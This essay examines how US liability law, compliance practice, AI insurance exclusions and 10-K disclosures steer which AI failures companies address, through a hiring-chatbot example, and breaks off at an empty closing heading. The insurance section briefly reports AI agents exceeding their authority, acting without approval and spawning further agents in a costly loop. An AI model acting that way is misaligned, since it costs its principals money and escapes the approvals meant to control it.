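# How existing law steers which AI risks companies attend to

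## What does existing law ask of companies that use AI?

Most of the US law that applies to companies' use of AI is older than the technology. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so courts and regulators apply privacy, product liability, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, which legislators and judges developed with databases, machinery, advertisements and employment tests in mind. These laws determine who can bring a claim when an AI system fails, and against whom. They may also influence which failures companies try to prevent. For example, a company that expects to be sued over leaked data but not over badly reasoned answers has a reason to spend its money on preventing leaks.

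Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton point out in the US chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) that no single US regulator has full authority over AI. Each agency applies its traditional mandate to AI in its own field. Some newer rules cover particular uses, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools and a Colorado statute on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027, but most duties still come from older law. The European Union has gone further and enacted a general AI Act, which can apply to American companies that serve the European market.

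In the United States, the laws that govern a task generally still apply when a company uses AI to do it. *No Loopholes for AI*, a memorandum for company directors by Vieira and Kerr-Shaw, gives the example that a lender must not discriminate, whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision. In their view, blaming the algorithm would carry little legal weight, just as blaming a spreadsheet would.

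### One chatbot, four bodies of law

Suppose an employer buys a chatbot that interviews job applicants by voice, scores their answers and rejects everyone below a cut-off. A software vendor built it and sells it to many employers.

Privacy law applies to the data the chatbot collects, such as names, work histories and voice recordings. It protects the people whom the data describe, and a violation is usually a failure of procedure, such as collecting data without consent or storing it carelessly. The United States has no general federal privacy statute. *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a draft outline by ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, instead lists a federal law on data from children under 13, another on health records, general privacy statutes in a growing number of states, and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy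 Act, which requires a company to get informed consent before it collects a faceprint or voiceprint. Most of the general state statutes exclude job applicants; California's is the main exception. State attorneys general do most of the enforcement, but Illinois also lets individuals sue, for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. An employer that took voiceprints from 10,000 Illinois applicants without consent could therefore face claims of $10 million, even if no applicant lost money. In Europe, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches of data protection law.

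Product liability law fits the chatbot less well. It protects people injured by a defective product, and according to ACT | The App Association's outline, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. The injured person normally sues under state law. Damages have no fixed amount and depend on the injury, covering medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Some products also have a regulator, such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for automated cars. A rejected applicant, though, has lost wages but suffered no bodily injury, and courts generally refuse to compensate purely financial loss in product cases. The loss would no longer be purely financial if the chatbot set a warehouse applicant a lifting test with the wrong weight and the applicant hurt their back. Even then, the vendor could argue that software is a service rather than a product,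 and courts have not agreed on this point.

If the vendor's sales material promises that the chatbot finds the best candidates and is free of bias, that promise falls under consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive, roughly, if it misleads buyers about something that matters to their choice. The test for unfairness is stricter. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce Section 5, but states have their own, often broader versions, many of which let buyers sue.

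How much a Section 5 violation costs a company depends heavily on whether the practice is new. The FTC can order a company to stop running a deceptive advertisement, but it normally cannot obtain a civil penalty for the advertisement alone, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains. It can seek penalties when a company breaks an existing order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or knowingly does something the Commission has already condemned in a contested order against someone else. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The agency may also require a company to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data, which could hurt an AI vendor more than the fine.

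Anti-discrimination law is the closest fit, because it treats the chatbot as a selection procedure, like a written test or a height requirement. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects applicants and workers from discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and separate statutes cover disability and age. An employer can violate Title VII by discriminating on purpose or through disparate impact, when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2021 to 2025, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer may keep a requirement that is truly job-related if no less discriminatory alternative exists.

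Both applicants and the federal government can bring these cases. What they can recover depends on whether the employer intended to discriminate. For intentional discrimination, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 1981a* allows compensatory and punitive damages up to a combined cap for each complaining person, from $50,000 at an employer with 15 to 100 staff to $300,000 at one with more than 500. For disparate impact it allows neither kind of damages, which leaves back pay and court orders to change the practice. If a screening model has picked up a biased pattern that no one at the company intended, the case will usually fall under disparate impact, where the company faces less financial liability.

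The caps have not changed since 1991, and inflation has more than halved their value. Congress requires the FTC's maximum, by contrast, to be adjusted for inflation. The Office of Rep. Bonamici's *Equal Remedies Act Fact Sheet* (2026), written in support of a bill to change the caps, argues that their decline has made discrimination cheap. But the fact sheet understates an employer's exposure. The cap applies per person, back pay falls outside it, and victims of intentional race discrimination can often use an older statute that has no cap. With thousands of rejected applicants, back pay alone could be large.

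The federal government has meanwhile pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact law. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that, under a memorandum that set a deadline of September 30, 2025, the EEOC closed its investigations of charges based only on disparate impact and sent the complainants letters allowing them to sue on their own. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject violate the Constitution. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Private and state-law claims survive it, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The employer with the chatbot therefore has the same duty under Title VII as before, but less reason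 to expect a federal investigation.

Courts are still working out how far AI vendors share liability with employers for discriminatory results. Under ACT | The App Association's outline, the employer remains responsible for a decision it delegates to an algorithm, while the developer is responsible for its own conduct, such as deception or negligent design. This division favors developers, whom the group represents. The employer and vendor can also shift the cost between them by contract. Chambers lists indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), audit rights and performance commitments among the usual terms of business AI agreements.

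### What a claim needs

A *cause of action* is the set of facts that entitles someone to sue under a given law. An applicant has one under Title VII if she can show that the chatbot rejected women far more often than men and that its questions had nothing to do with the job. Some injuries have no legal remedy and therefore, according to USLegal's *Cause of Action Law and Legal Definition*, give rise to no cause of action.

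A claim can fail because the injury is of the wrong kind. A *cognizable harm* is one that a court will recognize and remedy, such as lost wages. Irritation at having to talk to a machine almost certainly doesn't qualify. To have *standing* in federal court, a private claimant must also show a concrete injury of their own. If a vendor's database holds a false score for a job applicant but no employer ever saw it, the applicant may lack standing even though the vendor broke a statute. State courts set their own standing rules, which is one reason claimants' lawyers care so much about which court hears a case.

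Laws also differ in how much fault they require. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a vendor ships an update to the lifting test without trying it out and an applicant is hurt. *Strict liability* requires no proof of carelessness, so the same applicant could recover from a vendor that had tested diligently, if the chatbot counted as a product and was defective. In many state courts, the difference is smaller for defects in design and warnings, because the courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, which is close to asking whether it took reasonable care.

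*Statutory damages* are sums that a law fixes for each violation or person, such as the $1,000 for an Illinois voiceprint. People who sue can collect them without proving the size of their loss. They matter most where each person's loss is tiny or hard to measure, because without them hardly anyone would find it worthwhile to sue.

### When a failure has a legal home

These pieces combine into a test for any failure mode, meaning any distinct way in which an AI system can go wrong or cause harm. A failure mode has a *legal home* when four things are in place:

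- a claimant or regulator who can bring a recognized claim;
- a defendant with a duty that the failure breaches;
- a link between the failure and the harm that the claimant can prove;
- a remedy, such as damages, a fine or an order to stop.

If the hiring chatbot rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men, the women it rejects can bring a claim because the employer has a duty under Title VII. The selection rates supply much of the proof, and a court can order back pay. If the chatbot instead rejects capable people more or less at random, in equal proportion across every group, as many people may lose out on jobs. But they generally have no claim, because American employers owe applicants no general duty to judge them competently. If the employer notices the problem, it might have a claim against the vendor for breach of contract or false advertising.

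Burrows argues that disparate impact law is one of the few legal incentives for making automated hiring tools work as advertised, since an employer that has to show a test is job-related will check whether it predicts performance. The argument has some merit, but an employer has to show that a test is job-related only after someone has demonstrated that it has an unequal effect. A chatbot that chooses applicants at random has no such effect, so an employer using it would not have to show this.

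Existing law often covers only part of a risk. Suppose the chatbot invents a gap in an applicant's career, a fabrication known as a hallucination. The Federal Trade Commission (2026) proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception in Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to companies that market AI. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal attributes hallucinations to technical and resource limits and does not treat them as Section 5 violations in themselves. Under that approach, the FTC would have no case based on the invented gap alone. It could still have a case against a vendor that had advertised the chatbot as error-free, because that false promise is ordinary deception.

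Legal protection against an AI risk can also weaken without any change to the statute. Under the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, claimants must prove that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome, and must identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer with less unequal results. The employer need only show that its practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. An applicant who has seen only a rejection email from the chatbot would struggle to prove either point. Vieira and Kerr-Shaw warn companies that a system they cannot explain may leave them unable to show that they met their duties. That warning is fair when the company bears the burden of proof, but an unexplainable system protects the company when the applicant must prove the case.

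### The thesis

The thesis examined here is that, of two equally harmful AI failures, companies spend more on preventing the one with the clearer legal claim. A claim is clearer when more of its four parts are in place, and more securely. The proposed mechanism is expected legal cost, which is the damages, fines and defense costs a failure could bring, weighted by probability. If the thesis is right, the employer in the example will pay to test selection rates by sex well before it pays to test whether the chatbot can recognize a good candidate.

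It would count against the thesis if companies spent as freely on failures that give nobody a legal claim, or if their spending didn't change when a claim appeared or weakened. The EEOC's retreat is a chance to check the second possibility. Employers that tested their hiring tools mainly out of fear of the agency should now be testing less, although the remaining private and state claims make the result harder to interpret. Measurement is a deeper problem. Companies seldom publish what they spend on each type of failure, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the harm of a lost job with that of a leaked voiceprint, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

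Companies might spend the same money without any legal pressure because they fear for their reputation, want to match or beat competitors, hope to avoid operating losses, or employ people who care about preventing harm. A biased hiring tool is embarrassing as well as unlawful, so the law is only one possible reason for spending money to fix it. Failures that embarrass a company or cost it money but give nobody a legal claim are more informative about the law's influence, as are violations that carry heavy damages but that customers would never notice.

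## How does a legal claim become a budget line?

A company can estimate the expected legal cost of a failure with a simple formula:

> expected legal cost = probability of the failure × probability of a successful claim × damages (up to the value of the company's assets) + expected fines + expected defense costs

The probability of a successful claim accounts for victims who never find out they were harmed, decide not to sue or lose in court. The company also has to weight fines and defense costs by their probability, and an American company usually pays its own lawyers even when it wins. The company's assets limit the total it can pay in damages, fines and defense costs, not just the damages.

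Companies can lower the cost of legal claims by paying for controls, such as extra testing or a human check on an AI system's decisions. If a company considers only its legal costs, a control is worth buying when it saves more than it costs.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs two AI systems, each of which will fail once next year and do $100 million of harm. The first failure harms 100,000 people. A statute entitles each of them to $1,000, and there is a 30% chance that the company will have to pay. The second failure costs ten million people $10 each but gives none of them a legal claim. For either system, the company could buy a $2 million control that would halve the number of people harmed. For simplicity, there are no fines or defense costs, and the company can pay in full.

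The first failure has an expected legal cost of $30 million. Spending $2 million on the control would reduce that cost by $15 million. The second failure has no legal cost, so the control would save the company nothing, even though it would prevent $50 million of harm in either case.

A company that considered only legal cost could spend too little even on the first failure. If that failure had a 10% chance of happening, the control would save the company an expected $1.5 million, less than its price, while preventing an expected $5 million of harm. The company could also spend too much. If the 100,000 people had lost only $10 each, the statute would still entitle them to $100 million, and the company would have reason to spend $2 million to prevent half a million dollars of losses. The Illinois voiceprint law can have this effect when applicants have lost no money, although its supporters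 could reply that it protects something without a market price.

### When damages exceed assets

A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the care that people and companies take. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and spend too little on its safety.

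In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), the loss if one happens is L, and the company's assets are y. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A strictly liable, risk-neutral company with assets below L instead minimizes x + p(x)y. Each dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all.

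If the company in the invented example owned only $20 million, the first failure would have an expected legal cost of $6 million, or 30% of everything the company has. A control that halved the number of victims would reduce the damages from $100 million to $50 million, but it would save the company nothing because either sum would bankrupt it. A control that halved the chance of the failure would save it $3 million. A company in this position has some reason to make a ruinous accident less likely, but no reason to make it smaller unless it can bring the damages below what it owns.

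Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing under negligence. Suppose $3 million of care would cut the probability of a $100 million accident from 20% to 10%, and victims always win if the company is liable. Under strict liability, a company with $20 million would reduce its expected payment from $4 million to $2 million, which is less than the care costs. Under negligence, the same care would reduce its expected payment from $4 million to zero, so it would spend the money.

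This matters for AI because a small vendor can have many users. For example, a start-up whose hiring chatbot screens applicants for hundreds of employers could cause far more harm than it could pay for.

### From the legal department to the audit

Companies rarely have good enough numbers to do this calculation for every way an AI system could fail, so lawyers and compliance staff have to sort the risks more crudely. Vieira and Kerr-Shaw advise companies to start with an inventory of their AI systems and rank them by risk, to concentrate limited legal resources on the most dangerous. For each important system, the company then identifies which existing regulations apply and builds those requirements into the system's development and use.

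Vieira and Kerr-Shaw also recommend handling AI within existing compliance processes where possible. For instance, a company would deal with biased algorithms under its anti-discrimination policy and a supplier's AI under its vendor policy. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, but it could leave a failure without an owner if no existing process covers it. In a company with a hiring chatbot, the privacy team would take responsibility for the voiceprints and the equal-opportunity team for the rejection rates of women. It is less obvious who would handle a chatbot that turned down good candidates at random. However, they also want companies to test important systems for accuracy and robustness as well as fairness, and they count reputational damage as a reason to rank a system as high-risk. An employer that followed all of their advice would probably find out that its chatbot judged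 people badly.

Many companies record the results in a risk register, a list that typically gives each risk a likelihood, a severity, a person in charge and a set of controls. A legal claim makes the severity much easier to fill in. For voiceprints, a lawyer can multiply the number of applicants by $1,000. No such figure exists for the harm done by arbitrary rejections, so a manager will have a harder time justifying a request for money to prevent them.

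Law only partly explains why such harms are hard to put in a register. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), argues that legislators who govern AI through risk assessment are borrowing a method from fields such as environmental law, along with its "policy baggage". The method commonly defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its measurable harm, so harms that are easy to measure tend to take precedence. Regulators can set an acceptable level of a toxic chemical more easily than they can tell a developer how fair an AI system must be. Identity theft is easier to count than a loss of dignity, even though both are privacy harms.

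Kaminski adds that numbers can hide policy choices. When American regulators used animal studies to set limits on carcinogens in food, they converted the results to humans using a factor of one hundred, a figure based more on intuition than on science. People who use the method also usually assume that the technology will be used and that their task is to fix it. An employer following this approach would try to fix its hiring chatbot and might never ask whether it should use one.

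Although Kaminski writes mainly about regulation, she counts companies' internal risk management as one of four models of it, and notes that companies adopt it partly to avoid liability. Her argument also supports a rival explanation for lopsided spending, which is that companies may neglect a failure because they can't measure it, whether or not anyone can sue. The $10 losses in the invented example are easy to measure but give nobody a claim, so if companies spent money to prevent them, that would suggest that measurement matters more than liability. Statutory damages make the two explanations harder to tell apart, because they put a price on harms that are otherwise difficult to measure.

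Once a risk is in the register, the compliance team sets up training, approval steps and tests to address it, and auditors check that staff have carried them out. Much of this work is record-keeping. Vieira and Kerr-Shaw warn that regulators will want evidence of human oversight, and that documenting it may be one of the hardest parts. In Bloomberg Government's *Businesses Already Face AI Compliance Issues With Existing Laws* (2025), Teddy Nemeroff and Veronica Glick tell companies to make sure they can prove their AI follows the law.

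Customers can also require controls by contract. Nemeroff and Glick suggest that a company buying AI agents, which take actions on its behalf, should treat the deal more like outsourcing than like buying software. They say the company should ask for auditable logs and service terms focused on safe operation, and should settle in advance who pays for unauthorized actions. A vendor that accepts such terms has a legal reason to prevent failures that no statute covers. For example, an employer could require a minimum accuracy from its hiring chatbot, though rejected applicants would still have no claim of their own.

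These are lawyers' recommendations more than descriptions of what most companies do. *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026) summarizes a survey by Gallagher, an insurance broker, of more than 1,200 businesses around the world. Fewer than half had a formal framework for managing AI risk or a plan for responding to AI incidents. Gallagher sells help with these problems, so it has an interest in finding them, but the result suggests that many companies don't yet have an established process for turning a legal claim into spending on AI risk.

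### When companies decide what compliance means

Money a company spends because of a law may do little to prevent the harm the law is meant to stop. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, an article co-written by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how this can happen in employment law, using internal grievance procedures for workers as a case study. First, professionals such as personnel managers promote a way to comply with a law. Organizations adopt it to reduce costs and to show that they are complying. Courts then adjust their idea of fairness to include the new practice. "Endogeneity" means that organizations end up shaping the law that regulates them.

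Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that grievance procedures, evaluation procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance with anti-discrimination law inside organizations, and that judges later came to defer to them. In federal cases from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred fairness from the presence of these structures without examining them closely. The correlation may exaggerate the effect of this deference, because a judge who already favored the employer might cite its policies to justify the ruling.

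A grievance procedure can lower the probability of a successful claim without lowering the probability of discrimination. Bias audits of AI could have a similar effect. If employers commissioned yearly audits of their hiring chatbots and courts came to accept an audit as a sign of fairness, employers would have good reason to pay for the audits and less reason to act on the results. Legislators, like judges, can defer to companies, and some newer AI laws are modeled on frameworks that companies first wrote for themselves.

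Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) makes the same argument about privacy. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, and studied product demonstrations and the industry's own literature. He concludes that people mistake weak training courses, audits and paper trails for actual compliance with privacy law. On this account, a large privacy budget is evidence that a company takes the legal risk seriously, but little evidence of how well it protects data. The same caution applies to measuring companies' concern about AI failures by their spending.

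Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) offers a more hopeful view of compliance staff. It draws on interviews with chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. These officers saw their job as respecting customers' expectations, which went well beyond following notice and consent rules. They credited this broader view partly to state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and partly to the FTC, whose wide powers over deceptive and unfair practices made it hard to predict what the agency would object to next.

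Bamberger and Mulligan's findings complicate the thesis that companies spend most on preventing the failures that lead to the clearest legal claims. If they are right, a vague law with an active regulator can widen a company's concerns more than a precise law, because staff can't satisfy the vague one by working through a checklist. But their interviewees were a select group of senior people describing their own work, whereas Waldman also interviewed engineers and vendors. Both accounts could be accurate if privacy officers have broad ambitions but limited influence over what engineers build. That influence matters for AI too, since many companies have put privacy staff in charge of AI.

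### Insurance as a second route

Insurance can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly bill, due whether or not anything goes wrong. An insurer can charge a careless company more, require particular controls or refuse to cover it at all. In Shavell's model, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. To cover the first failure in the invented example, an insurer would have to charge at least $30 million, or $15 million if it knew that the $2 million control was in place. The company would then buy the control to get the lower premium. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way, and a fully insured company would have no financial reason to buy the control.

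Insurers can verify physical safety devices more easily than behavior, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Many AI controls depend on behavior. An insurer could confirm that a company's software requires a person to approve each payment, but would struggle to find out whether that person reads what they approve.

Companies with few assets also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go toward losses they would not otherwise have to pay. Governments can respond by making insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this requirement tends to make parties more careful when insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful when insurers can't. It may also keep parties with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

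Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. They covered many AI-related losses because nothing excluded them, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a policy for technology companies' errors could cover faulty software. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to what happened about 20 years ago, when insurers discovered that their ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber insurance.

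Insurers worry about AI because it can repeat one mistake so quickly. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed. The result would be thousands of identical claims instead of one faulty unit, and insurers have little history to help them estimate how often this will happen.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard insurance forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures people or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some kinds of copyright infringement. One form removes all of this cover for harm arising out of generative AI, and the other two remove parts of it,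 according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Some insurers have written exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's applies to policies that cover professional errors and directors' personal liability, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Directors who approved an AI system without proper oversight could therefore lose their cover when shareholders sue them. The legal blog Policyholder Pulse describes a somewhat narrower exclusion by Hamilton that applies only to generative AI and names ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples.

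Other companies have begun to sell the coverage that these exclusions remove. Testudo, a start-up working through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, designed a policy for businesses that use generative AI from outside vendors. Starting January 1, 2027, the US insurer Cowbell will offer a policy to small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, as Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports. Munich Re and Armilla, which works with Lloyd's, also sell insurance for AI failures.

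| Exclusion or policy | What it names | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ISO exclusion CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI | Independent Agent |
| ISO exclusion CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI | Independent Agent |
| ISO exclusion CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI, in cover for products and completed work | Independent Agent |
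| Berkley's exclusion | Any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI | National Law Review |
| Hamilton's exclusion | Claims involving the use of generative AI in any way | Policyholder Pulse |
| Testudo's policy | Financial loss from AI errors, defamation, infringement of intellectual property, bodily injury, property damage and disclosure of protected data | Independent Agent |
| Cowbell's policy | Agents exceeding their authority or acting without approval, exposed data, inaccurate or unsafe output, manipulation by attackers, unstable behavior, model drift (a change in performance over time) and algorithmic discrimination | Insurance Journal |

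The ISO exclusions keep the existing legal categories of injury and add a broad condition about the technology involved. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 35 08, defines generative AI as a trained system with the "ability to create content or responses". A vision system that only sorts parts into good and bad doesn't create content in the ordinary sense, but an insurer might argue that each classification is a response.

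The exclusion could also apply when AI played only a small part in the injury. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes a researcher's warning that a builder who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision could lose cover if that work contributes to a later claim. For the vendor of the hiring chatbot, the broadest ISO form could remove cover for a claim by an applicant who hurt their back in a badly designed lifting test. It probably wouldn't affect cover for discrimination claims, which companies normally insure against under a separate employment policy.

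How many businesses have lost cover is still unclear. The same article reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, found 4,078 state records of insurers filing generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, with 2,369 already in force. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, treats the second number as a count of policies, but it is a count of filings. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it. The article names large insurers that had filed either the ISO forms or their own versions by April, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG. According to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed, expects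 rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it.

Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach than a blanket AI exclusion. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has a commercial reason to object, but the breadth of the ISO definition supports his point.

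When an insurer excludes a failure from coverage, the company has to pay for it. A large company then has a stronger reason to prevent the failure, especially if its premium didn't depend on its precautions. A small company may respond differently, because without insurance it can lose no more than it owns. The judgment-proof problem then returns, and the people the company harms may go unpaid.

The new policies could make businesses more careful if insurers take their precautions into account. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell will consider how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority it gives them and what controls it has. Testudo promises to avoid invasive and time-consuming audits, which should make its policy easier to sell but may leave the insurer knowing less about which customers deserve a lower premium.

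Cowbell's list includes several failures that don't clearly fall under privacy, product liability, consumer protection or anti-discrimination law. The policy can cover them because it pays for a business's own losses as well as claims by others. In one of Cowbell's scenarios, an accounts agent misreads approval records and pays for canceled orders, and some of the money is lost when a supplier goes bankrupt. In another, a quoting agent gets stuck in a loop of launching more agents, which runs up usage charges while it sends customers the wrong prices. An insurer that covers these losses has a reason to ask about spending limits and approval steps, even if nobody could sue over them.

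That reason is weaker when the losses fall on outsiders who have no claim. Cowbell's policy may pay to correct inaccurate output and notify the people who received it. But if ten million strangers each lost $10 and could not sue, as in the invented example, the insurer would owe them nothing and would have little reason to offer a discount for the control that would have protected them.

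## Which AI risks get companies' attention and money?

Companies keep their risk registers private, but US public companies have to publish something similar. The Risk Factors section of their annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the 10-K, must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A company that hides a serious risk can face SEC penalties and shareholder lawsuits. If legal claims steer companies' attention, companies should write more in these sections about AI failures that someone can sue over than about other AI failures.

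### What companies tell their investors

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 10-K filings for AI-related words. The filings came from over 7,000 companies and covered the reporting years 2020 to 2024. The researchers found about 110,000 matches and checked 385 of them by hand. Only two of those had nothing to do with AI.

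The share of companies that mentioned AI in their Risk Factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. Some companies (26%) mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section that describes their business. They may be worried about hackers or competitors using AI, or about AI tools that their own staff use.

The researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies to find out which AI risks the companies meant. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 at random from those that had just named AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. They sorted 444 sentences into four kinds of risk. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risk, eight on competitive risk, five on risks to society, and two on reputation. The order was the same in all three groups.

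These averages are more reliable as a ranking than as counts. The 20 newcomers contributed about 109 sentences in total, an average of five or six each, yet the paper reports an average of nine on legal risk alone. The averages may leave out companies with no sentences of a given kind, or count some sentences more than once.

The lead for legal risk supports one step in the thesis, that companies see law as a major way for AI to cost them money. It doesn't show that they pay most attention to the failures with the clearest legal claims, because the legal category covers compliance costs, uncertain regulation and possible lawsuits as well as intellectual property. The first three are ways for a company to lose money and don't identify what its AI might do wrong. One investment company in the sample, for instance, warned that the EU's AI Act could bring administrative costs and penalties.

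The sentences on risks to society say more about particular failures. The most common subjects were misuse by outsiders, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and privacy or security problems caused by a company's own use of AI. About 30% of the companies in both the random group and the technology group mentioned discrimination or toxic content. None of the 50 companies mentioned:

- environmental harm from AI;
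- job losses and other economic displacement;
- dangerous AI capabilities;
- multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact;
- pollution of the information ecosystem, for example by AI-generated content.

Few of the people affected by these harms could sue. A translator whose trade is shrinking has no general claim against the companies that sell or use translation software, and neither does a reader who has to search through machine-written junk. The list fits the thesis well, but the sample is small, and larger reviews find some of these subjects. Greaves (2025), in *Their capital at risk*, examined a year of changes in the filings of the large US companies in the S&P 500. Ten utilities, about a third of the sector, had added references to AI's growing energy needs. Mentions of risks to jobs were rare. Deloitte's *Disclosure Trends From the 2025 Reporting Season*, which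 covers Fortune 500 filings up to March 2026, includes effects on the labor market among the challenges companies describe.

A more serious problem is that disclosure rules under US securities law cover risks to the company, so harm to other people belongs in a 10-K only if it could lead to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business for the company. A utility might mention AI's demand for electricity because it has to supply that electricity, regardless of its views on climate change. A company could spend heavily to prevent a harm that gives nobody a legal claim and have no reason to mention it in its 10-K. A subject's absence from 10-Ks is therefore weak evidence about whether companies spend money on it.

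### Why another count puts reputation first

The Conference Board, a business research group, also counts AI risks in the filings of S&P 500 companies. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that the share of companies naming AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025. In April 2026, the group reported that the share was 83% as of December 2025. The 2025 figures are higher than Maastricht's 43%, probably because they cover larger companies and later filings.

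More surprisingly, the two counts rank reputational risk differently. In the August 2025 count, 38% of companies cited it, more than any other kind of risk, and 20% cited cybersecurity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had found fewer sentences on reputation than on any other kind of risk.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups define reputational risk. The Conference Board includes failures that could make a company look bad, such as AI projects that disappoint (mentioned by 45 companies), mistakes by AI that deals with customers (42) and mishandled personal data (24). Fortune (2025) reports that the category also includes hallucinations, competitive threats and bias. The Maastricht researchers would have put bias under risks to society and competition under its own heading. They also counted intellectual property as a legal risk, whereas the Conference Board lists it separately.

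Another difference is that the Conference Board counted companies that mentioned a risk at all, while the Maastricht averages measure how much companies wrote about it. A company that wrote one sentence about its reputation and ten about the AI Act would count once toward each risk in the Conference Board's totals. This difference probably matters as much as the definitions, because the press release's counts for legal risks, intellectual property and privacy add up to at most 96 companies, compared with about 190 for reputation.

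Neither ranking can show whether law or reputation has more influence on companies. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), on large European companies, calls reputation a "transmission channel", in which a biased or incorrect output damages trust, and this can lead to lost customers, closer attention from regulators and lawsuits. An employer that writes that a biased hiring chatbot could harm its reputation might be thinking about any of these consequences.

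A third ranking comes from Intelligize, which sells a tool for searching company filings. Its *What SEC Filings Reveal About AI Risk* reports that companies most often discussed AI risk in their filings under cybersecurity, data privacy and information technology. This result is also hard to interpret, since a cyberattack can hurt a company directly as well as expose it to claims from people whose data it lost.

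### Newer filings, and how little they say

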